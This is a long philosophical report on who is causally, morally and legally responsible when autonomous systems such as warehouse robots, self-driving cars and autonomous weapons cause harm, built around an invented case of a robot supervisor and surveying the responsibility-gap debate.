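# Moral responsibility and causal control in harms from autonomous systems

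## What it means to cause, control and be responsible for a harm

Autonomous systems are machines and computer programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, such as self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots, warehouse robots and software agents that write and run code for a user. When such a system injures someone or destroys something of value, several parties may have contributed: the operator, whose job is to run or supervise it; the developer, the organisation that designed, built or trained it; and often a separate deployer, which put it to use. Dividing responsibility among them is harder because the word "responsibility" has several senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four. A person can be responsible in the sense that she caused something, had a job or duty, owes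 a legal penalty or payment, or deserves moral praise or blame.

An invented case helps to distinguish causing a harm, controlling it and being responsible for it. Mara supervises twelve warehouse robots from a desk with one screen for each robot and a button that stops any of them. She sends robot seven on a routine delivery. A worker has knelt in its aisle to pick up a spilled box, and the robot's vision software, trained mostly on images of people standing, labels him as loose packaging. The danger shows on Mara's screen four seconds before the robot drives into him and breaks his leg.

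Her position depends on the details. In the first version, she has sent robots down that aisle hundreds of times without trouble, and she is dealing with an alarm on another screen when the worker kneels. The collision would not have happened without her command, so she is part of the cause, but it is hard to see what she did wrong. In the second, she is looking at screen seven, sees the man, and finishes typing a message before she reaches for the button. She had control and did not use it. In the third, she is again looking elsewhere and cannot act in time. But a month earlier she had agreed to her manager's request to go from four screens to twelve, knowing that she had already missed two near-collisions with four.

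### Being a cause

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which a person's act caused a harm if the victim would not have suffered it without that act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant test of "cause in fact" in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs). Mara meets it in every version, since she sent the robot. The clerk who took the order, the worker who spilled the box and the engineers who chose the training images also meet it. Because any accident has many but-for causes, courts also require "proximate cause", a less clearly defined test that excludes connections that are too remote, freakish or hard to foresee.

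The but-for test can also miss causes. Suppose two robots strike the worker at the same instant, each hard enough to break his leg. Neither collision was necessary for the injury, yet courts routinely hold both culpable parties liable in such cases. Porter, Ryan and their co-authors suggest a wider test, on which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the harm. They count everyone who meets this test as *a* cause and leave aside who was the main one. Some formal models, and tort law in places, instead treat causal responsibility as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when several causes combine, the strength of each party's causal connection can be one factor in dividing liability, along with degrees of fault.

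An operator often contributes to an accident by failing to act, and the law is more cautious about imposing liability for omissions than for acts. A person who fails to prevent a harm is usually not liable for it, even if she could have prevented it, unless she has a special status, has undertaken the task or has created the danger. A visitor standing behind Mara's chair who sees the kneeling man and keeps quiet would usually not be liable. Mara can be liable for her silence because she took on the watch.

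Many people hear the word "cause" as an accusation. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England advises its patient-safety investigators to avoid the word altogether because of its association with blame and liability, but they think this worry is overstated, because being a cause is only one of the conditions for blame or liability.

### The conditions of moral responsibility

To be morally responsible for an outcome is to be a fitting target of blame or praise for it. The philosopher Zoë Porter, in a doctoral thesis that preceded the joint paper, gives the usual conditions. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, lists four, normally treated as individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

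- agency: the person can reason and has the psychological capacities that make moral appraisal appropriate at all;
- causal contribution: she was a factor in bringing the harm about, though she need not have been the main one;
- control: what happened was, in the relevant sense, up to her;
- knowledge: she was not acting in ignorance of what she was doing or of its likely consequences.

Someone who fails either of the first two is exempt, meaning the question of blame does not arise. Someone who fails either of the last two has an excuse. On nearly everyone's view, the robot is exempt. The philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss argues in uniaktuell's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026) that autonomy alone is not enough for responsibility. She says a system would also have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and make independent decisions, and she doubts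 that current systems meet those criteria. The status of companies is more contested. Porter argues in her thesis that a corporation cannot be morally responsible because only the individuals inside it understand anything. The later joint paper treats institutions as moral agents, but only in a weak sense that reduces to the agency of their members. On either view, blaming the warehouse company means looking for people within it.

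The knowledge condition protects Mara from blame in the first version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* has a similar example, in which someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused it, but her ignorance may still clear her of blame. Ignorance can itself be negligent, though. If a notice about the vision software's trouble with kneeling people had sat unread in Mara's inbox for a week, "I didn't know" would sound like a much weaker excuse.

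### Control and the time available

For a supervisor, control means the ability and the opportunity to change the outcome in the time available. Suppose that Mara looks at each screen in turn for two seconds. She needs about a second to recognise a danger and press the button, and the robot needs another second to stop, so she must see the danger in the first two of the four seconds. A round of twelve screens takes 24 seconds, so she will look at the right screen in time in at most one accident out of six. With four screens and an eight-second round, it would be at most one in two, although the button works equally well in both cases.

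Philosophers draw finer distinctions. An operator's control over a machine is indirect, because she exercises it through some mechanism, and Porter sees no reason why that alone should excuse anyone: people act through devices all the time. She also takes over a distinction from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Regulative control is the ability to do otherwise. Guidance control is what a person has when an outcome issues from her own deliberation and responds to her reasons, and it can exist without the other kind. The standard illustration comes from Harry Frankfurt. A man decides by himself to do something that a hidden meddler would have made him do had he wavered. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. (Critics dispute whether the example really removes his alternatives.)

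This may not carry over to a supervisor who fails to act. Suppose a technician has neglected to reconnect Mara's stop button. Mara doesn't know this, and when she sees the man, she decides out of spite to let the robot hit him. She deserves blame for that decision, but it is much harder to blame her for the injury, because the robot would have broken his leg whatever she did. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when two people's failures to act would each have been enough for a harm, courts mostly hold neither person liable for it. The ability to make a difference seems to be the control that matters most for someone whose job is to interrupt a machine.

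In the third version, Mara had almost no chance of stopping the robot, but she had agreed to the arrangement that put her in that position. A person who is responsible for her own loss of control cannot use it as an excuse. Philosophers call this tracing back, because it traces responsibility for an uncontrolled harm to an earlier choice that the person did control. As Carolina Sartorio states the principle, someone who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for another thing it causes, provided that she could and should have been aware of the likely consequences. Mara knew about the near-collisions, so she probably meets this condition.

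How much blame this puts on Mara depends on facts the story has so far left out, such as whether she could have refused the task without losing her job, and on whether anyone should have given it to her. Porter and colleagues propose that a fair assignment of duties is clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with her other duties. Catching a two-second warning on any of twelve screens is not achievable, which counts against the manager who asked for it but does not fully clear Mara. Honoré (1998), in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, observed that people mostly take on responsibility by assuming control of a situation or purporting to control it. By sitting down at the screens, Mara in effect told everyone on the warehouse floor that somebody was watching. Where nobody made a culpable earlier choice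 of this kind, some philosophers see a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for it.

### Blame, answerability and repair

Even if Mara is blameless, she may owe the injured man an answer. Porter splits moral responsibility into two stages. At the first, the harm is attributable to a person in a way that makes it right to ask her to answer for it. At the second, others judge her answer and may blame her. *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era?* (2022), a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, similarly describes answerability as at most an obligation to explain one's conduct. On its account, blame depends on whether the explanation contains a justification or an excuse. Some writers use the term differently and make answerability itself the basis of blame.

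Kiener (2024) thinks a person can be answerable without being at fault, and uses Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. Most people would find something missing in a driver who shrugged, pointed out that he had done nothing wrong and drove on. Mara is in a similar position in the first version, although a machine did the steering, and a reader may feel that this weakens her link to the injury.

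The duty to repair is also a separate matter. Honoré gives the example of tripping someone by unavoidable accident. The person who did it is not to blame, but owes an apology, a hand up and, if necessary, help in getting treatment. Someone who did nothing can also owe repair. For example, parents whose children break a neighbour's window should pay for it, whether or not the parents were at fault. So the warehouse company might owe the worker his medical costs and lost wages even if nobody behaved badly.

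### Legal liability

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment for a harm. Its main forms differ in how much fault they require.

- *Negligence* makes a person liable when she owed the victim a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of a reasonable person in her position, and thereby caused a harm within the scope of that duty.
- *Strict liability* requires no proof of fault.
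- *Product liability* makes producers pay for harm from defective products, often strictly, though a defective product can also support a claim in negligence.
- *Criminal liability* normally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, recklessness or knowledge, although many regulatory offences drop the mental element.

Mara's typing a message in the second version looks like negligence. The developer might face a product liability claim in all three versions if a court found its vision software defective. The robot cannot owe anything, because no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons.

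An employer may also have to pay for an employee's civil wrongs, which lawyers call vicarious liability. Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility as necessary for liability, while *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, allows that a party can bear vicarious responsibility without having contributed causally. These claims are consistent if the causal requirement applies to the employee, who must have wrongfully caused the harm for the employer to be liable.

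### Degrees of autonomy and the operator's job

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works with little human direction, whereas philosophers use the word to mean, roughly, governing one's own life. Autonomy in the engineers' sense is a matter of degree, and Porter measures it along three dimensions: how far the system operates without direct human intervention, without continuous human oversight, and without explicit instructions for getting from input to output. People usually have the first in mind, and it underlies the SAE scale for driving automation, which runs from driver support at Level 0 to full replacement of the driver at Level 5.

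A system can be high on one dimension and low on another. Mara's robots score high on the first because they drive themselves. They score lower on the second because people watch them, at least nominally. They score fairly high on the third because their vision software learned its categories from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. This also makes it harder for anyone to foresee that the software will classify a kneeling man as packaging.

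What an operator can control depends on how she is involved in the machine's actions. Some operators approve each action before it happens, like a programmer who confirms every command that a software agent proposes. They can reject any action, but it is hard to know when they should. Others monitor the machine and may intervene, as Mara and safety drivers in self-driving cars do. They have control only between noticing a danger and the harm itself, and only if they were paying attention. Still others set the task and leave. A user who tells an agent to free up disk space and then goes to lunch controls the wording of the request and the permissions he gives the agent. He has no further control until he returns, and by then the agent may have deleted files he wanted to keep.

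The same person can move between these roles in an afternoon, and a job title may describe one role while the working conditions amount to another. Mara is officially a monitor, but with twelve screens to watch, she is closer to someone who sets tasks and can't closely follow how each is carried out.

Whether someone is to blame for a harm also does not settle whether holding them liable would prevent it. In the first version Mara is blameless, yet a rule that made her pay for injuries might lead her to check the aisle before each delivery. In the third she may deserve some blame. The threat of damages might have led her to refuse to watch twelve screens, but it would not help her watch them all at once. We therefore need different kinds of evidence to determine when an operator is morally responsible for harm that an autonomous system does and whether holding the operator liable prevents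 such harm.

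## Philosophical arguments about blame without control

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with ordinary machines. An operator who runs a machine as its manual describes accepts responsibility for what it does, because she knows from the manual how it will behave and so has control over it. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. Occasionally nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover drops into a hole. We don't blame the technician, and society absorbs the cost.

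Matthias then supposes that the rover steers itself and learns. It records images of the ground it crosses and how difficult each stretch was to cross, and it avoids ground that looks difficult. If this rover drops into a hole, the operator can point out that she didn't command it to go there. The programmer can answer that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias gives a similar example of a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child.

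Three years later, Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the idea to weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He considers blaming the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, and the aircraft itself, and rejects all three options.

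The two papers share an argument that we can set out in steps:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning system does harm through behaviour it acquired for itself, no developer, deployer or operator had that control and foresight.
3. The machine is not a fitting target of blame.
4. There are no other candidates.
5. So nobody is morally responsible for the harm.

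This conclusion amounts to a gap only if somebody *ought* to be responsible. Nobody was responsible for the loss of the first rover either, and Matthias finds nothing troubling in that. Sparrow argues from the ethics of war that somebody ought to be. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and he concludes that sending such weapons into battle is wrong. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, so he asks for changes in moral practice and law instead. By the time The Irish Times (2023) interviewed him, he thought closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple.

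Many harms from autonomous systems do not test the argument. Oimann (2023) separates easy cases from hard ones in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate over lethal autonomous weapons systems. In an easy case, such as when an engineer programs a weapon to attack civilians, the engineer is responsible and the machine is only a tool. In a hard case, no human acted intentionally or carelessly. The first version of Mara's accident, in which she was dealing with another alarm, is a hard case when we ask whether she is responsible, but it may be an easy one when we ask about her employer or the developer.

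### Control without the ability to do otherwise

Philosophers disagree about what kind of control Premise 1 requires, though the premise itself looks obvious. In 1969, Frankfurt used the example of a hidden meddler to attack the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. The meddler, Black, is ready to manipulate Jones's brain if Jones seems about to decide against Black's wishes, but he never has to.

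Critics ask how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees Jones's choice, then prior events in the story determine that choice, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't grant that he is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently at the last moment.

Fischer and Ravizza accepted Frankfurt's verdict that Jones is responsible, and argued that this is because he has guidance control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain its two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. That is, in a good range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic who can't go into the street to help someone fails this condition, although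 he sees that he should. Second, the process must be the person's own, which means that she sees that her choices affect the world and that others may react to her because of them. A victim of brainwashing fails this condition. Jones meets both, since the way he actually made up his mind responded to reasons, and Black played no part in it.

In one of their examples, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin is random, so she can't blame it for the result. An operator who knowingly leaves a decision to an unpredictable machine is in much the same position, if the choice to use the machine was hers.

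Frankfurt's case gives less support for blaming a supervisor who fails to prevent something. For events in the world, Fischer and Ravizza also require that the outcome be sensitive to what the person does. They imagine a man on a beach who sees a child drowning and decides not to bother, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching her. Most people blame him for the decision but not for the death. The same goes for Mara when her stop button is disconnected. So if Frankfurt is right, premise 1 doesn't require the ability to decide otherwise. But someone whose job is to interrupt a machine still needs the power to affect what it does.

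The foresight half of premise 1 needs a small change to refer to what a person could and should have foreseen, since negligent ignorance is no excuse.

### Two inattentive operators

Premise 1 also conflicts with how people blame one another. Suppose Mara has a colleague, Idris, who runs the same desk at night. Both have the bad habit of reading messages for half a minute while the robots are moving. Once, while Mara is reading, a man kneels in an aisle, the software mislabels him, and the robot breaks his leg. Nothing goes wrong while Idris is reading. Neither of them controls when the man kneels or when the software fails, so if people deserve blame only for what they control, Mara and Idris deserve the same amount. But almost everyone would blame Mara more, and Idris might never be criticized at all.

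Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this problem famous in a pair of papers in 1976, under the name "moral luck". Nagel's examples include a lorry driver who neglects to have his brakes checked, and who has far more to reproach himself with if a child runs into the road than if none does. Nagel saw no comfortable way out. We can't easily give up the idea that blame requires control, but applying it strictly leaves very little for us to be responsible for, because luck affects the results of our actions, the situations we meet and the characters we bring to them. Williams focused more on the unlucky person's experience. He argued that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own rightly feels a special regret, which Williams called agent-regret, that no bystander could share.

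One reply is that an accident draws attention to carelessness we would otherwise have missed, and that if we knew everything about Idris, we would judge him as harshly as Mara. Michael Zimmerman argued instead that Mara is responsible for *more things* than Idris, because she is also responsible for the injury, but isn't *more to blame*. This fits the case well because it explains why Mara owes the injured man something that Idris doesn't, without implying that she was a worse operator.

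An operator's luck also differs from that of Nagel's driver because it may be the foreseeable result of someone else's decision. Nobody decides how often children run into the road, but the developer strongly influences how often the machine fails, and the deployer decides how many machines each person watches. If the vision software had failed half as often, Mara and Idris could have continued their bad habit for about twice as long before someone got hurt.

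### Whether learning systems remove control and foresight

Matthias supports premise 2 with a short history of programming. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can inspect and correct the program at any time. A neural network stores its knowledge in a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people have to infer what it has learned by testing it. A system that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) may keep learning while in use, and its mistakes are part of how it improves. An autonomous agent may also act where its creator can't see it. Matthias argues that supervision doesn't restore control when the machine has more information than the supervisor or handles too much too quickly, like the software that dispatches sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

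*The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) describes a loss of control over what a system does and a loss of understanding of how it does it. The paper points out that safety engineers have traditionally tested one example of a design and trusted the other copies to behave the same way. Copies that learn from different surroundings will start to behave differently after they leave the factory, and it may be hard to tell a design error from a learning error.

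The argument is weaker for systems that do not learn during use. Developers often fix a system's weights before release, and can then test the same version that people will use. They may still be unable to predict its behaviour in a new situation, but they cannot say that it learned the behaviour after release.

A more serious objection, which Matthias anticipates, is that people can know a risk without knowing which particular harm will result. He allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* lifts without proper warnings, but he thinks statistics don't help determine who is responsible for a given failure. He says that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors. That is true, but a company that expects three lifts in a hundred to do worse knows enough to take precautions, and we regularly blame people for imposing risks even when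 they didn't know who would be hurt.

Sparrow considers a version of this objection. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will stray and bears responsibility for the people they kill, so perhaps the same should hold for an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon. Sparrow replies that an autonomous weapon differs from an inaccurate one because it chooses its own targets, so the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. He compares it to a child soldier, who is independent enough that his commander doesn't fully control him, but not mature enough to bear responsibility himself.

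The comparison may work against him. Most of us blame commanders who send children into battle, partly for giving lethal decisions to someone who couldn't answer for them. Johannes Himmelreich disputed the same step in 2019, arguing that commanders do have control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, and that being in command can make people responsible for what happens under them. This is a good defense of blaming deployers, but it is less convincing for someone like Mara, who commands the robots in a limited sense but didn't choose them, can't retrain them and may not be free to leave them switched off.

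### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

The usual example of tracing responsibility to an earlier choice is the drunk driver. When she crashes, she may be too impaired to control the car or understand what she is doing. But she is responsible because she chose to drink earlier, knowing that she would drive home and that drunk drivers cause accidents. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that the same method can clear a driver. If somebody slipped a drug into her tea, responsibility is traced to that person instead.

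Some philosophers extend tracing to cases with several people and a machine. A modern airliner has a collision-avoidance system that can swerve the plane away from danger, and pilots normally defer to it in an emergency, though they can override it. Suppose the cockpit prevents a pilot from avoiding a crash. He may be responsible if he could have discovered this before take-off and didn't check. But he can't inspect everything himself, and he relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them failed to do their part, responsibility may trace to that person. On this view, designers also have a duty to build systems whose limits an operator can discover without undue difficulty.

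Tracing is hard to apply when nobody could have foreseen the harm at the time of the earlier choice. Manuel Vargas raised this problem in 2005 with the example of Jeff, who as a teenager sets out to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular. The plan works. Years later, as a manager, he lays people off with casual cruelty and no longer notices anything wrong with his behavior. We want to blame him, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen those layoffs. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that it is enough that he could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly.

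The reply is plausible for Jeff but risky as a general rule. Suppose Mara agreed to watch twelve screens before anyone had seen a near-collision, and the developer installed new vision software a week later. She could foresee that she would miss more with twelve screens than with four, but not that a robot would take a kneeling man for packaging. If we describe the harm as loosely as "something going wrong with a machine", anyone who switches one on could foresee it. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) gives a good example of why such loose foresight isn't enough for responsibility. A traveller who knows he might be mugged on holiday, plans the trip carefully and goes anyway isn't responsible if someone mugs him. A reasonable test is whether the harm a person could foresee, and how likely it seemed, gave her good reason to choose differently. The drunk driver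 had such a reason, but Mara's is much weaker in this version of the story.

### Whether a machine could take the blame

Sparrow defends premise 3 by arguing that blame makes punishment appropriate and that punishment involves suffering. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or scrap it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moves us. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow adds that machines capable of such suffering would undermine the purpose of robot armies, since we would have to mourn them as we do soldiers.

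Lauwaert and Oimann reach a similar conclusion from a weaker requirement in their 2025 book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*. They argue that there is no point in holding someone responsible who can't be affected by other people's reactions, and that current machines can't be. Being affected isn't enough, since dogs feel pain and we don't hold them responsible when they knock over a vase. But Lauwaert and Oimann also note that moral practices have changed a great deal over the centuries, and they leave open whether our practice of holding others responsible might change too. Hoffmann-Kolss (2026) doubts whether current systems grasp good and bad consequences, which also counts against holding them responsible for now.

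*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate and assign as it finds useful. Its model is maritime law, under which a court can "arrest" a ship that causes damage and sell it to pay the claim when the owner is hard to reach. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, imagine a software agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it does harm, a court could seize its funds or stop its software.

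This would give victims someone, or something, to collect from, but the agent would be no more a fitting target of resentment than the ship is. Leibo and his co-authors would dispute this distinction, because they think calling something moral is a way of sanctioning people and stressing how important a norm is. On the ordinary understanding of blame, however, their proposal fills a gap in liability but doesn't refute premise 3. Whether sanctions could deter machines directly is a separate, economic question.

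### Many contributors and four kinds of gap

Even if no single person had enough control over a harm, several people may each deserve part of the blame. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and killed nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship's design made things worse. It was hard to work out who was responsible for how much. But this "problem of many hands" is a problem of knowledge, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody would be to blame even if investigators knew everything.

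Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by dividing responsibility for a weapon's actions within the military chain of command. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke worry that sharing responsibility can be unfair to people who did nothing malicious or negligent, and that when everyone is responsible, no one may answer for anything. We can avoid the unfairness by blaming only people who had a share of control and misused it. Sharing blame then leaves fewer gaps, but one remains whenever nobody meets that condition.

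Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has run several problems together. They separate four:

- A *culpability gap* exists when nobody deserves blame because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Their example is a crash that better conduct could have avoided but that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
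- In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain to one another what they did and why. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to give her patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- A *public accountability gap* is the same failure between officials and citizens. Software can move decisions from caseworkers to programmers and private contractors, whose work the public rarely gets to examine.
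- An *active responsibility gap* opens before any harm occurs. The people who design, control or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Matthias's argument concerns only the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created this gap, since large bureaucracies have long been able to do harm for which no individual is to blame. They still think it matters, because people who can regularly escape blame for wrong behaviour have less incentive to prevent it, and angry victims may look for a scapegoat. The active responsibility gap probably matters most for prevention, because an engineer who believes that safety is someone else's job can do a lot of damage even if we can easily blame him afterwards.

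### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats began to call for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned Fischer and Ravizza's theory into a definition that could guide designers. They treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply the test that Fischer and Ravizza applied to a single mind to the people and machine together. This combined system must meet two conditions.

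The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts in its environment. They illustrate it with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by looking for snow in the background, as researchers later noticed. Because it was tracking the wrong property, it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Mara's robots have the same defect. The people who run the warehouse want the robots to stop for human beings, but the software has learned to stop for things that look like people standing up.

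The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition. The same might be true of the warehouse, if the engineers know about the training images and only Mara feels responsible for injuries.

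On this account, a person with a finger on a button may have no meaningful control, for example if she presses it by reflex whenever a light comes on. An unsupervised vehicle can still be under meaningful human control. For example, if it can't deal safely with cyclists, planners can give it a lane that cyclists don't use.

A weapon can meet both conditions of the definition while carrying out an unlawful attack, because it is doing what its commander wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and say that meaningful control is necessary but not sufficient for good behaviour. They also accept that people will disagree about which reasons are relevant and how well a system must respond to them. More awkwardly for this report, someone can satisfy the tracing condition without having been able to prevent a particular accident. Mara would satisfy it if she read the notice about the software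 and knew that she would have to answer for injuries, but she would still have had only a small chance of looking at screen seven in time.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci handle this case better because they call for a match between what the system requires of the people in it and what those people are able to do. They want to avoid both impunity for avoidable accidents and the scapegoating of operators, for which Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone". The theory works best as advice to the people who build and deploy a system. It largely doesn't dispute premises 1 to 3, but designers can use it to keep premise 2 from becoming true.

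### Philosophers who doubt the gap

Several philosophers think the problem is exaggerated, though Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, who summarise their views, disagree. Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a moral responsibility gap, because our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new machines. Peter Königs finds it unclear when such gaps occur and why they would matter morally if they did. A blameless accident leaves a gap only if someone must be to blame even when everyone took proper care, and his second doubt is about that premise.

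Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller developed a related view in 2016. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault, as long as the builders took reasonable precautions. They would treat autonomous weapons similarly. They argue that society should reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person, and set the limit on failures as low as is technologically feasible. If a machine meets that limit and still kills someone wrongly, nobody is culpable, and this is not a moral failure in our practice of blame.

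Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they think this answer comes too early. Engineers know what reasonable care looks like in building a bridge, but people disagree about what it looks like for a system that nobody fully understands. A standard of technical feasibility might leave the engineers to set the limit themselves. They mention that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone decide what counts as medical negligence.

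Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) proposed replacing the responsibility gap with a "control gap". They think every harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. The real danger, in their view, is that we will use machines whose risks are higher than is morally acceptable, because the machines' control falls short of the guidance control we expect of people. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average is no less blameworthy when he does something wrong. That's true of the employee, but it doesn't show much about machines, which can't do wrong if premise 3 holds.

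The sceptics seem right about cases in which everybody met a sensible standard of care. Such a harm is sad, and somebody may have to pay for it, but it is no more mysterious than any other accident in which nobody was at fault. Their position is weaker where no agreed standard exists yet, because "nobody was careless" may then only mean that nobody has decided what care would require.

Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon argued in 2025 that the debate about responsibility for autonomous systems repeats an older dispute about the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Some philosophers think that people are responsible *because* others fittingly resent or thank them. Others think that resentment is fitting only because of some prior fact about the person, such as the control she had. Philosophers in the first camp can expect a community's practices to adapt to new machines.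 Those in the second camp think that no change in practices can make an operator deserve blame for something she didn't control.

### Retribution and tragic choices

Victims may still want someone to suffer, whatever philosophers conclude about blame. In 2016, John Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for the mismatch between people's desire to see a wrongdoer punished and the possible lack of a suitable wrongdoer when a robot did the harm. Compensation doesn't satisfy this desire, because the victims want punishment rather than money. Danaher feared that the public would turn on scapegoats and lose confidence in the law, though he also saw an opportunity for people who want less retribution in criminal justice. His argument requires only that the desire for retribution be common and hard to get rid of, not that it be justified.

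In 2022 Danaher went further and argued that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. Some moral choices are tragic, in the sense that every option wrongs someone or sacrifices something important. For example, a doctor may have to decide which of two patients gets the last bed in intensive care. She might persuade herself that the choice was easy, pass it to a colleague, or make it and live with the guilt. Danaher suggests that leaving some of these decisions to a machine would spare people that burden and do less harm than passing them to another person, but only if we then resist the urge to find someone to blame.

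This argument is reasonable for a narrow range of decisions. Someone still has to decide how the machine should choose between patients, so part of the burden may only shift to a committee. The argument also gives little support for holding no one accountable for ordinary accidents. Nobody at the warehouse faced a dilemma, because the robot should have stopped and the only competing consideration was perhaps the cost of a second supervisor.

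### Accepting responsibility in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) agree with Sparrow that somebody must bear responsibility for everything done in war. If nobody is responsible by default, they propose that a person of sufficiently high standing volunteer by writing a "blank check". This person would accept responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if only that agreement connects them to the weapon's actions. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this a form of scapegoating. They add that it won't work for self-driving cars because their users typically don't hold high office.

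Their own proposal also settles responsibility beforehand, but it applies to every user. In a free society, they argue, a right to act comes with a duty to respect the same right in others, and anyone who violates that duty becomes liable to blame or punishment. A machine can't take on the duty, so it has no right to act freely. A user who deploys a machine lends it part of her own right and remains accountable for how the machine uses it. They expect this to make users more careful and indirectly push companies to make safer machines.

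It is hard to see how such an undertaking could make a person *blameworthy*. To blame someone is, at least in part, to judge that she acted badly or cared too little about other people. Suppose a general investigates a weapon thoroughly, deploys it with every precaution and signs a promise to take the blame for whatever it does. The weapon then kills a civilian in a way that nobody could have foreseen. Her signature doesn't make her investigation any less thorough. Similarly, promising to take the blame for a brother's thefts doesn't make someone a thief, though he may then have to compensate the victims.

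Maximilian Kiener made a similar distinction in 2022. He denied that a commander can make herself liable to blame and punishment simply by saying so, but argued that people can make themselves *answerable*, before or after the harm, by an act of will much like giving consent. A commander who does so could also promise compensation, which creates an ordinary duty to pay. These duties are worth having because Sparrow's grieving relatives want to know who is responsible and why their relative died, and someone who has promised to answer can tell them at least part of that.

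Acceptance can still lead to blame indirectly. A general who signs without looking into the weapon is reckless with other people's lives, and we can blame her for that. Someone who accepts responsibility for a machine may also take on new duties, such as inspecting it or withdrawing it when it goes wrong, and deserve blame if she neglects them. In both cases she is herself at fault, and her acceptance matters because it helped define her duties.

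The proposal therefore depends heavily on who accepts responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens had in mind a person of high standing, who can usually refuse a weapon, demand more tests or call it back. If Mara instead signed a form, at the warehouse's request, accepting responsibility for all twelve robots, she might owe the injured man an explanation, and perhaps money she doesn't have. But she would be no more likely to look at the right screen in time.

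## Formal models of causation and blame

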